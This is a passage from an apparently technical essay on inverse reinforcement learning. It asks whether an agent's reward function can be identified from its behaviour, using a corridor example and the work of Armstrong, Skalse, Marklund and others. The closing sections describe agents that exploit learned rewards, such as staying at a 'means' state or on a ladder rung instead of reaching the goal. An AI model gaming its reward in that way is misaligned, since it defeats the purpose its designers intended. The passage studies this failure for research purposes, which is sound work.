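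The gym example shows how much two reward functions can differ despite the new tie. If the reward for exercising changes from −16 to −1 and the reward for the benefits from 30 to 0, exercising is still worth −1 and going home 0 to a sophisticated agent that has joined. Joining is also still worth −1, because the agent knows it would then go home. So the agent makes the same choices, and the same mistakes at the same rates. Under the original rewards, it wants the benefits of exercise but is too impatient to earn them, while under the changed rewards it doesn't care about them. A patient agent with γ = 0.9 would join and exercise under the original rewards, for a return of 8.9, but go home under the changed ones.

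Skalse and Abate show that this example is typical. In nearly every task of this kind, each reward function has an alternative that fits the impatient agent equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The only exception is when the agent discounts the first step of delay by exactly γ. Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically is therefore not enough to work out what they would do if they were patient.

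### When we don't know how the agent errs

So far, the observer has known what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell from behavior alone whether the agent was the shortsighted one with the deviation reward (the last row of the table) or the farsighted one with the treasure reward. Both go 71% of the time and open the door 87% of the time, but the farsighted agent plans ahead for the treasure, while the shortsighted one can't plan at all and dislikes each departure from a certain routine. The same construction works in any environment, because the deviation reward gives each action an average reward equal to its advantage.

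Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form. They use "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

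They single out three pairs that fit every policy but explain nothing. In the first, the reward is 0 for everything and the planner follows the policy. In the second, the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner looks one step ahead, much like our shortsighted agent with the deviation reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. We can reverse any other pair in the same way. For example, an agent will walk straight to the treasure if it hates the treasure and always does the opposite of what would serve its ends.

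These pairs imply very different ways to help the agent. We should unlock the door if it loves the treasure and brick the door up if it hates the treasure. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behavior makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Does simplicity choose the right explanation?

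Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help us reject the explanation that the agent hates the treasure and always errs, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a pair fits the policy, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build each of the three empty pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing a pair also takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite.

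The other half of their argument is a conjecture that the explanation we would accept for a human being is much more complex than the empty ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how far a person falls short of their own ends in each situation. For example, seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods. An explanation would have to give the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational, so the behavior alone may not supply this information.

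One reply is that a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available. If the treasure were in a building with thousands of rooms, a list of the penalties in the deviation reward would be enormous, and the shortest program for computing them would probably start with the reward of 10 for the treasure and plan ahead from there. The shortsighted agent's reward function would then contain a description of the farsighted treasure-seeker, so the whole explanation would be longer than the one it was meant to replace. This reply seems right, and it shows that the conjecture needs a better argument than the complexity of human beings. But the treasure-seeking explanation is shorter by only a few lines of code, and it could be the longer one in a different programming language.

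Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could also fit every event with an empty explanation in which the universe began with nothing and its only law is a list of everything that happened next. If Occam's razor can reject that explanation, perhaps it can also reject an empty planner. However, the cases differ in what we want to know. Any planner and reward that together give the right policy are enough to predict behavior, but we separate the two because we want to know which parts of the behavior serve the agent's ends and which are mistakes, and we can't learn that from correct predictions alone.

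We could also ask the agent, but its answer would be one more piece of behavior. When people say that they would exercise if they were more sensible, they seem to be talking about the split itself. To use such a remark as evidence, we have to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows their own ends, which is already an assumption about the planner.

### Which assumptions would help?

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which ends are likely. Assuming that people err only at random is too strong, since it means mistakenly treating every systematic bias as a preference. More promising approaches allow for specific biases,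 such as hyperbolic discounting, or start from random error and adjust the planner to fit the behavior.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor plans ahead with γ = 0.9 and errs at random with β = 1. This assumption about the planner rules out the shortsighted agent and the one that hates the treasure, but the treasure, key and deviation rewards still tie. To choose among them, we also need an assumption about the reward function.

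If we assume that waiting and walking back earn nothing, the four formulas above give V(S) = 9 and V(K) = 10, and the only reward is the one for the treasure. If we instead assume, as many textbooks do, that reward depends only on the state the agent is in, then both actions in a state earn the same. The formulas again have a single solution, a reward of about −1.11 for every step, including the step into T. An agent with this reward function gets nothing from the treasure and wants only to end the episode. Neither assumption looks unreasonable, and we can't learn which one is true from any mistake the agent makes.

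## Would behavior in changed circumstances reveal an agent's ends?

We often find out what people want by seeing what they do when their circumstances change. If someone who claims to love their job resigns the day after winning the lottery, we conclude that they were working for the money. Until then the job and the money had always come together, but the win gave them money without the job. An experimenter can try a similar test in the corridor by leaving the key where it is and removing everything it leads to.

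Behavior in changed circumstances can distinguish some pairs of ends, but it can't distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward. It shows which whole histories an agent prefers, but not when in a history the reward arrives. Several papers assume that reward functions have a narrower form than R(s, a, s') and prove that behavior in only two environments can then identify a reward function almost completely. The assumption rules out reward functions that the behavior alone would leave possible.

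### The dead-end key

Suppose K is a dead end, so once the agent has the key, both of its actions leave it at K forever. At the start, it can take the useless key or go without it. The table gives the return for each choice.

| Reward function | Take the key and stay at K | Wait at S forever |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure reward | 0 | 0 |
| Treasure reward plus 1 for picking up the key | 1 | 0 |
| Key reward | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 | 0 |
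| Deviation reward | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | −9 |

As with the bricked-up door, the test exposes the agent with the bonus but not the one with the key reward. For the second agent, the penalty of 1 on every later step at K cancels the reward of 9 for taking the key.

One could object that this test is unfair, because we wanted to know whether the agent would want the key if it led to nothing else, and the key leads to a penalty of 1 per step. But the experimenter can't remove the penalty by rearranging the corridor. An agent that has taken the key must either stay at K and lose 1 per step, or leave and lose the reward it got for taking the key. Removing the penalty would mean changing the agent's reward function, and then we would be testing a different agent.

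More elaborate environments don't help. An agent's behavior in any environment depends only on how it ranks gambles over the whole histories that could follow from its starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of such gambles determines the reward function except for its units, the rewards for steps that can never occur, and any potential-based shaping. (If there are several possible starting states, the potential must be the same in all of them.) An experimenter who could build every possible environment would therefore learn how strongly the agent prefers fetching the treasure now to fetching it later, but not whether it earns its reward at the key, at the treasure, or only avoids penalties.

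### Ties that a new environment breaks

Changed circumstances do distinguish between many other rewards that fit the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the key-collecting agent, also trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. Reaching a coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit the agent's behavior equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

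In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fit both "find the line" and "find the yellow thing", and the agent's choices in the new maze showed which described it better.

New environments can also change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the trained agents went for the coin much more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call environments "distinguishing levels" when the intended goal and a proxy for it require different behavior. Their training method depends on having some of these levels, and they note that a designer may need other assumptions if none are available before the agent goes into use.

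No level distinguishes the treasure reward from the key reward. In CoinRun, too, different rewards fit the agent's behavior equally well even after the experimenters move the coin. The new levels show that the agent heads for the right-hand end, but not whether it would be rewarded on arrival or a little for each step to the right, with the same amount subtracted if it stepped back to the left.

### Identifying a reward from several environments

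Amin and Singh are more optimistic. They argue that an experimenter who chooses the right environments can remove all the ambiguity except the units and any added constant. Suppose an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. An experimenter can build walls that force it to choose between x and y. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, we learn that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

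An experimenter who can build any environment can infer an agent's rewards systematically from its choices. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between staying in one state forever and moving to another, which shows which state has the higher reward. Repeating this with other pairs identifies the best and worst states. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is nearly indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

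Observing an agent in different environments still helps when the experimenter can change them only in limited ways. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the experimenter could only build walls. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to reveal its reward function (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Their agents earn a bonus for unpredictability, as in the maximum causal entropy model, and their reward function r(s, a) depends on the state and the action. In a single environment, an observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the agent's behavior. But a reward function that explains the behavior in two environments has to satisfy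 two sets of equations at once.

To see when this leaves only one answer, consider what we could add to a reward function without changing behavior. In the first environment, we can add any term of the form w(s) − γΣP(s' | s, a)w(s'), where w assigns a number to each state. This is potential-based shaping with the potential −w, averaged over the next states. The second environment has its own transition probabilities P̃ and discount factor γ̃, and allows terms built in the same way from some function w̃. An addition goes unnoticed in both environments only if

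w(s) − γΣP(s' | s, a)w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ΣP̃(s' | s, a)w̃(s') for every state s and action a.

Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this equation can hold only when w or w̃ is the same in every state. The term added to the reward is then a constant, so the observer can identify the reward function up to a constant.

This condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations it contains. With n states, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. This can happen even when the environments differ only in the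 agent's discount factor, provided that the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied next states.

### How the form of the reward breaks the tie

These theorems are correct, and so is the theorem that shaping-equivalent rewards lead to the same best behavior in every environment. Both can hold because "the same reward function" means something different in each.

Suppose the drawer that holds the key jams, so that "go" leaves the agent at S. In the original corridor, we could describe the key reward as giving 9 for the act of going from S. An agent with that reward function still receives 9 every time it tries the jammed drawer, for a total of 90, and it will pull at the drawer forever. An agent with the treasure reward has no reason to try it, so the jammed drawer distinguishes the two agents.

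But we defined the key reward so that it gives 9 for the step from S to K. When going leaves the agent at S, the step from S to S gives 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The agent with this reward function has no more interest in the jammed drawer than the treasure agent has.

Cao and colleagues point out that r(s, a) loses no generality in a fixed environment, because we can replace R(s, a, s') with its average over the possible next states. However, that average depends on the environment. Under the treasure reward, opening the door averages 10 if the door always works, 5 if it works half the time, and 0 if it is bricked up. An agent that wants the treasure in all three corridors therefore has a different r(s, a) in each. If we keep r(s, a) the same across them, we assume that the agent gets as much reward from pushing at a bricked-up door as from opening a working one.

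Suppose that neither of two shaping-equivalent reward functions depends on the next state. Their difference, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then can't depend on the next state, so Φ must have the same value everywhere and the difference must be a constant. Each family of shaping-equivalent rewards therefore contains at most one reward function of the form r(s, a), apart from constants. An observer who has watched enough environments can find the right family, and can then use the assumption that reward doesn't depend on the next state to identify the reward function within it, up to a constant.

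Suppose an observer watches the treasure agent in the original corridor and in a second one where "go" leaves it at S and "open" leaves it at K. These two corridors are value-distinguishing. If nothing earns reward after the episode ends, the only r(s, a) that fits the agent's behavior in both is, surprisingly, about −1.11 for every step, which is the reward function from the end of the last section. It is shaping-equivalent to the treasure reward, with Φ(S) = Φ(K) = 11.1 and Φ(T) = 0.

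If we instead treat T as a place where the agent stays forever, we may add a constant to the reward for every step, including steps at T. Adding 1.11 gives a reward of 0 for every step before the treasure and 1.11 for every step with it. The observer can't tell whether the agent dislikes every moment without the treasure or enjoys every moment with it. They would also reach the same conclusion about the agent with the key reward and the agent with the deviation reward.

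### Do ends have to take a narrow form?

If an agent's ends could only take the form r(s, a), or only attach to states, then the identification theorems would determine more about those ends than the dead-end test does. Attaching ends to states has some appeal because it fits the idea that what we want is for the world to be a certain way. It also rules out odd reward functions that reward the agent for getting a key and then penalize it for having one.

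Some people love buying things but find owning them a burden. Many other ordinary ends are also events, such as winning a race, keeping a promise or seeing a city for the first time. An agent rewarded for a state keeps receiving the reward for as long as the state lasts, so such a reward can't represent an end that the agent achieves once. An agent rewarded for an act receives the same reward whether or not the act succeeds, but someone who wants to get a key out of a jammed drawer isn't satisfied by just pulling at the drawer.

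This limitation affects behavior. For example, no reward function of the form r(s, a) leads to the same behavior in every environment as that of the agent that gets a bonus of 1 whenever it picks up the key. Enough experiments could therefore show that the narrow form is wrong for such an agent. But they could never show that the form is right for an agent, because if some r(s, a) fits everything the agent does, so does every reward made from it by shaping, and most of those have the wider form.

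Whether a reward depends only on the state also depends partly on how we describe the task. Skalse and colleagues note that we can turn a task with the general form of reward into an equivalent one with a narrower form by adding states. For example, we could split K into "has just taken the key" and "still has the key", and split S in a similar way. The key reward then depends only on the state the agent arrives in: 9 for having just taken the key, −1 for still having it, and −10 for having just walked back. Amin and Singh's procedure would now require the agent to stay forever in the state of having just taken the key, which is impossible in any environment. So their theorem depends on which states someone chooses to list as ones where the agent could remain.

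The general form has another problem, unrelated to shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward function inferred in one environment doesn't guarantee good behavior in another, however similar the two are. If the door always opens, the step from K to K never occurs, and the observer can assign it any reward. If the observer assigns it a million and the door later begins to stick 1% of the time, that step adds 10,000 to the average inferred reward for trying the door, and most of that reward now comes from the chance that the door sticks. Watching the agent with the sticking door would correct this mistake but wouldn't distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward.

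### Choosing which environments to try

An observer who accepts the narrow form still has to choose which environments to use. Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule of always picking the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidates, whatever the agent does there. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to get. For example, a laboratory can easily vary the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator to show a robot how to lift it. The method first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations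 left uncertain. In the experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. With such a reward, a second environment can expose a change that amounts to shaping in the first. For example, adding 9 to the reward for "go" and subtracting 10 from the rewards for "open" and "return" amounts to shaping in the original corridor, but not when the drawer jams.

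Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher who knows the reward can help a learner infer it. They show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their teacher therefore first chooses a set of environments that rule out different candidate rewards, then decides what feedback to give in each. With the same amount of feedback, learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the feedback evenly.

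Both papers measure success by how well the learner acts in other environments. That is a sensible goal for an engineer, but it doesn't require the inferred reward to match the demonstrator's ends. Some ends may never affect behavior. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that nothing else affects. An agent could want sunshine for its own sake and behave exactly like one that doesn't care, because nothing it does makes sunshine more likely. An experimenter would have to give the agent some control over the weather to find out whether it wants sunshine.

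### Changing the agent's patience

Besides changing where actions lead, an experimenter might change how much the agent cares about the future. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the key reward keeps its old numbers, the dead-end key is worth 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 8. The agent still gets its 9 at once but now gives little weight to the later charges, so it takes the key. The treasure agent stays indifferent, so we can tell the two apart.

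This is why Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues can sometimes identify a reward from two discount factors in one environment. It is also why Skalse and Abate warn that if we infer a reward from an agent with one discount factor, we can't rely on it to find the best behavior with another. Rewards that lead to the same behavior under the first discount factor can lead to different behavior under the second.

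Whether lowering γ reveals an agent's end or alters the agent depends on what γ represents. If it represents the agent's patience, lowering it produces a different agent, with the same reward function but less concern for the future. The change can still be informative if the agent has a separate setting for γ and we know that adjusting it leaves the reward function alone. Without such a setting, we see only that a less patient agent behaves differently, and we have to assume that its rewards stayed the same.

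But γ can also represent the risk that the episode will end. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, and the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step. The potential is 10 at K and 0 once the episode has ended, so shaping adds 10 when the agent reaches K safely and subtracts 10 if the episode ends while it is there. On average, taking the key adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and each step at the dead end subtracts 0.1 × 10 = 1, as before. If the experimenter raises the risk to 50%, taking the key adds 5 on average, and each step at K subtracts 5. The later losses have an expected total of 5, so the dead-end key is again worth nothing. Here the experimenter has changed only the agent's circumstances, and the tie remains.

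### Cutting episodes short

Someone who learns that they have a month to live may give up their diet but keep visiting their grandchildren. We naturally take this to show which of the two they valued for its own sake. A deadline can also distinguish the agents in the corridor. An agent with the key reward that takes the dead-end key on its first step gets a return of 9 if the episode stops there, about 5.9 if it stops after 5 steps, and about 1.2 if it stops after 20. It takes the key because the episode ends before the remaining penalties. The treasure agent gets 0 in every case.

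Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect as a problem for designers and gave an example in which it leads an agent to choose a final state that earns nothing over one that earns 100. The remedy, as before, is to set the potential to 0 wherever the episode stops. Grześ adds that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. With this remedy, taking the key on the last step in the corridor would earn 0 instead of 9.

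Cao and colleagues show that an observer can use a deadline to identify an agent's reward function up to a constant, even in a single environment, if the rewards stay the same over time and the observer sees how the agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. In the corridor, a deadline three steps away is enough. With one step left at S, for example, the treasure agent has no use for the key because it can't reach the treasure in time, but an agent with the key reward still takes it.

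However, the observer must already know what the final state is worth to the agent when the episode stops. If an agent with the key reward assigns −10 to being stopped while holding the key, it makes the same choices as the treasure agent at every stage, so the observer can't determine from its behavior whether it assigns that value.

Which assumption we can defend here depends on what stopping involves. If stopping is an event in the world, such as a power cut, it is one more step that the reward function has to cover. The full shaping rule gives −10 for the step from K to "off", so the deadline does not separate the two reward functions. If the agent instead doesn't count anything after a certain step, the deadline does separate them. However, an experimenter who imposes such a limit on an agent that used to care about the whole future has changed the agent.

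### Choosing where to start

Shaping changes every return from a given state by the same amount, but the amount can differ between states. We might therefore ask the agent where it would rather start. The treasure agent would choose K, where its value is 10, over S, where it is 9. An agent with the key reward has a value of 0 at K and 9 at S, where it still has the chance to take the key, so it would choose S. An agent with the deviation reward has a value of 0 at both and is indifferent.

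This seems to be the cleanest test so far, since it changes neither the agent's patience nor its concern for the future. But to choose a starting state, the agent must already be somewhere. We can put it in an anteroom with one door to S and another to K. For the treasure agent, going to K is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going to S is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For an agent with the key reward, we have to decide what the steps out of the anteroom earn. If we apply the full shaping rule with a potential of 0 in the anteroom, entering K earns 9 and entering S earns 0. Going to K is then worth 9 and going to S is worth 8.1, as for the treasure agent, so both agents go to K.

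The agents choose differently only if the steps out of the anteroom earn nothing. In that case, an agent with the key reward gets 9 for taking a key and nothing for being given one. Someone who enjoys finding bargains might have similar preferences, and an experimenter could reasonably look for signs of them. The choice of door can't show why an agent goes to K, because it might want the treasure or enjoy being given a key.

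Even if we assume that the anteroom is neutral, an agent that wants the treasure and an agent that only wants the episode to end would still make one choice alike. Both would choose to start with the key. Under the reward of −1.11 for every step, the value of K is −1.11 and the value of S is −2.11. K is better by 1, as it is under the treasure reward, because the potential that connects the two reward functions is the same at K and S.

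## Would choices between short stretches of experience reveal an agent's ends?

The rewards that shaping adds cancel only over a whole history, so cutting a history off in the middle leaves some of them uncancelled. Instead of watching an agent act, we could therefore show it two short stretches of experience and ask which it prefers. A stretch that ends just as the agent picks up the key includes any reward for the key, but not the later penalties that cancel it.

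Choices between short stretches of experience look like the best behavioral test so far. They distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward if the agent ranks the stretches only by the reward inside them. But an agent that also considers what each stretch leads to will value picking up the key for the sake of the treasure, and then both rewards again lead to the same choices. This matters in practice because engineers often train AI systems on reward functions that they infer from people's choices between short clips of behavior.

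### Counting only the reward inside

A fragment is a finite run of steps, such as S to K, or S to K to T. If a fragment has n steps, starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ, shaping changes its return from G to

G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term disappears over a whole history but remains in a fragment. For example, the step from S to K and the step from S back to S both earn 0 under the treasure reward, so an agent that counts only the reward earned within the fragment is indifferent between them. The two steps earn 9 and 0 respectively under the key reward, and 0 and −0.9 under the deviation reward.

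Suppose the agent makes random mistakes, picking each fragment with probability proportional to exp(β × its return). With β = 1, it picks the fragment from S to K 50% of the time under the treasure reward, over 99.9% under the key reward and 71% under the deviation reward. The shortsighted agent moved from S to K at the same rates, because it also counted only the reward for the next step.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent compares all possible fragments in this way and we know β, its choices determine the reward for every step that can occur. To see why, suppose the agent chooses between a single step and an empty fragment, which has no steps and so a return of 0. If the step earns x, the agent picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), and we can solve for x. For example, if β = 1 and the agent picks the step 73% of the time, the step earns about 1.

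Noisy choices between whole histories reveal less. Like the rankings of gambles in the last section, they can't distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward.

The result for fragments depends heavily on the agent making mistakes. An agent that never errs reveals only which fragment it prefers, not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two options: a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10, and a safe option that earns 0. An agent would rank the three outcomes in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

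It also matters that the fragments can differ in length. Researchers usually show people two clips of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward raises both returns by the same amount and doesn't change the choice. But that constant can change what an agent does. As we saw, an extra 2 on every step is enough to stop the corridor agent from ever opening the door. Clips of equal length can still reveal the difference between the treasure reward and the key reward, because that difference isn't a constant.

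### Choosers who look ahead

Few people would judge a short stretch of experience only by the rewards inside it. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a chess player who cares only about winning but will still tend to prefer a stretch of play that captures the opponent's queen, although nobody wins during it. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it is the only one that contains a penalty.

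Marklund and Van Roy model such choices by the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the fragment's last state to the reward inside the fragment. They leave out discounting. With discounting, the bootstrapped return is

B = G + γⁿV(sₙ)

Shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to G, but it also lowers the value of the last state by Φ(sₙ). The new bootstrapped return is therefore

B' = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) + γⁿ[V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ)] = B − Φ(s₀)

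The leftover term that revealed the shaping is gone, so the returns of all fragments from the same starting state change by the same amount. The agent's preferences between those fragments therefore stay the same.

| Reward function | S to K, reward only | S to S, reward only | S to K, looking ahead | S to S, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure reward | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Key reward | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
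| Deviation reward | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

An agent with the treasure reward gets nothing during the step from S to K but ends with the key, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent with the key reward gets 9 during the step and expects nothing more. If they look ahead, both prefer this step over waiting by 0.9, and with β = 1 both pick it 71% of the time. The bootstrapped return of a single step is its Q-value (averaged over outcomes, if they are random), so we learn no more from these choices than from watching the agent choose between going and waiting.

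The tie holds even if the agent is wrong about the future. It might wrongly believe that the door sticks half the time, or expect to act badly later on. Its estimate of V(K) would be different, but shaping would still lower that estimate by Φ(K), because the added rewards cancel along every history the agent might imagine.

If we asked the agent to suppose that everything stops when the fragment ends, we would be reintroducing the deadline from the last section, and we would have to know what value the agent assigns to being stopped.

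Knox and colleagues recruited people online to choose between short stretches of a delivery game, in which the driver earns 50 for reaching the destination, loses 50 for running into a sheep and loses a little on most other moves. Regret, which measures how much the driver's actions lose compared with the best ones, predicted people's choices better than the total reward inside each stretch. When actions have deterministic outcomes, regret is V*(s₀) − B, with B calculated from optimal values. Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s₀), so regret doesn't change, even when the two stretches start in different places.

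The same paper proves that choices based on regret "identify" the reward function, while choices based only on the reward inside the fragments may not. Neither result contradicts the calculation above or the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Knox and colleagues count a reward function as identified if we can find one with the same optimal policies, and by that standard the treasure, key and deviation rewards are all correct answers. Their negative result concerns fragments of equal length or choices without mistakes, whereas the theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows fragments of any length and requires mistakes.

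### Recovering goals from choices that look ahead

Marklund and Van Roy nevertheless prove that choices based on the bootstrapped return reveal an agent's reward function, apart from its units and an added constant, even if the agent's beliefs are false. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they like clips where the robot heads left. An observer who assumes the person knows the layout would conclude that they want the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead estimate the reward function separately from the value the person assigns to each position, so they attribute the left edge's appeal to its value and not to a reward.

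They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Only one of them believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side of the grid. From about 15,000 choices between three-step clips, the method recovered the shared reward function in both cases, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels and only the rewards differ.

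In the corridor, walking back from K to S and waiting at S both end in S. Under the treasure reward, each has a bootstrapped return of 8.1. Under the key reward, waiting is still worth 8.1, but walking back is worth −10 + 8.1 = −1.9. The difference of 10 is the potential at K. The key agent therefore prefers to wait, while the treasure agent is indifferent.

The test succeeds because the fragments start in different states, so it has the same weakness as letting the agent choose where to start. The fragment from K includes the penalty for giving up the key but not the 9 that the agent earned for taking it. An agent that counts how it came to hold the key may not prefer waiting by a margin of 10. An agent that judges by regret won't either, because regret is 1.9 for walking back and 0.9 for waiting under both reward functions. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to cover regret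 by adding a quantity that depends on the starting state. But if we don't know that quantity, it could be higher by Φ(s₀) for an agent with the key reward, and then we can no longer tell the two reward functions apart by comparing fragments with different starting states.

Their proof also assumes that rewards have the form r(s, a) and that the agent will compare any sequences of states and actions, even impossible ones. We could then ask whether it prefers "go" leading to K or "go" leaving it at S, as when the drawer jams. If the reward for going is the same in both cases, the choice depends only on what K and S are worth. Once we know the differences between the states' values, we can work out the rewards from the agent's other choices, even if it compares only fragments that start in the same state.

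However, this gives the same answer for both of our agents. Each prefers the successful "go" by 0.9, so an observer who assumes the form r(s, a) concludes that holding the key is worth 1 more than being at the start. That is correct for the treasure reward, but under the key reward, holding the key is worth 9 less than being at the start, and the agent prefers the successful "go" because it earns 9 on the way. As in the last section, the choices are consistent with both rewards, and the observer reaches a single answer by assuming a narrow form of the reward.

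### Treating means as ends

The most common way to learn a reward function from choices between clips, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people count only the reward inside each clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens if people also consider what could come after the clip and the method ignores this.

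If rewards attach to states and people compare pairs of single steps from the same state, the reward for the starting state is the same on both sides. A person who looks ahead therefore chooses by the values of the two next states, but a method that infers rewards from these choices attributes them to the rewards of those states. If the comparisons link all the states together, the reward function that fits best is the optimal value function, V*, plus a constant. The inferred reward then measures how useful each state is, but the method treats it as how much people want that state for its own sake.

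Their example shows how badly this can turn out. An agent moves among three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, here 25. When the agent tries to move from the common state, it reaches the means only 10% of the time. From the means, it can stay or move on to the goal. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the objective is to maximize the average reward per step.

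The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 12 steps on average, ten in the common state and one in each of the others, and earns 25 − 1 = 24, or 2 per step. A state's value is the total amount by which the rewards from there on exceed this average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the goal is worth 25 − 2 = 23 and the means is worth 23 − 1 − 2 = 20.

| State | Reward | Value, and so fitted reward |
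|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 20 |
| Goal | 25 | 23 |

An agent that optimizes the fitted reward can get 20 on every step by staying at the means. A full cycle would earn it only 20 + 23 = 43 in 12 steps, or about 3.6 per step. So it stays there and never reaches the goal. Its average true reward is −1, the worst possible.

The agent can stay at the means even if the fitted reward is only partly value. With these numbers, a mixture of 84% reward and 16% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and getting back to the means takes long enough.

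V* is also the potential that designers would most like to use for shaping, but shaping rewards the agent for an increase in value and penalizes it for a decrease, rather than rewarding it for being in a valuable state. In this example, which has no discounting, shaping adds 20 for reaching the means, 3 for going on to the goal and −23 for returning to the common state, which sum to 0 over a cycle. Shaping adds nothing for staying at the means, so the agent still loses 1 on every step there and does better to move on.

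The corridor agent shows the same contrast. Suppose we add V*(s) to the treasure reward on every step that starts in s. Walking to the door then earns 9, walking back earns 10 and opening the door earns 20. Fetching the treasure is worth 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27, while shuttling forever is worth about 95, so the agent never opens the door. If we add γV*(s') − V*(s) instead, we get the deviation reward, and the agent opens the door.

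Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people, and the agent stayed at the top rung. It kept earning the learned reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

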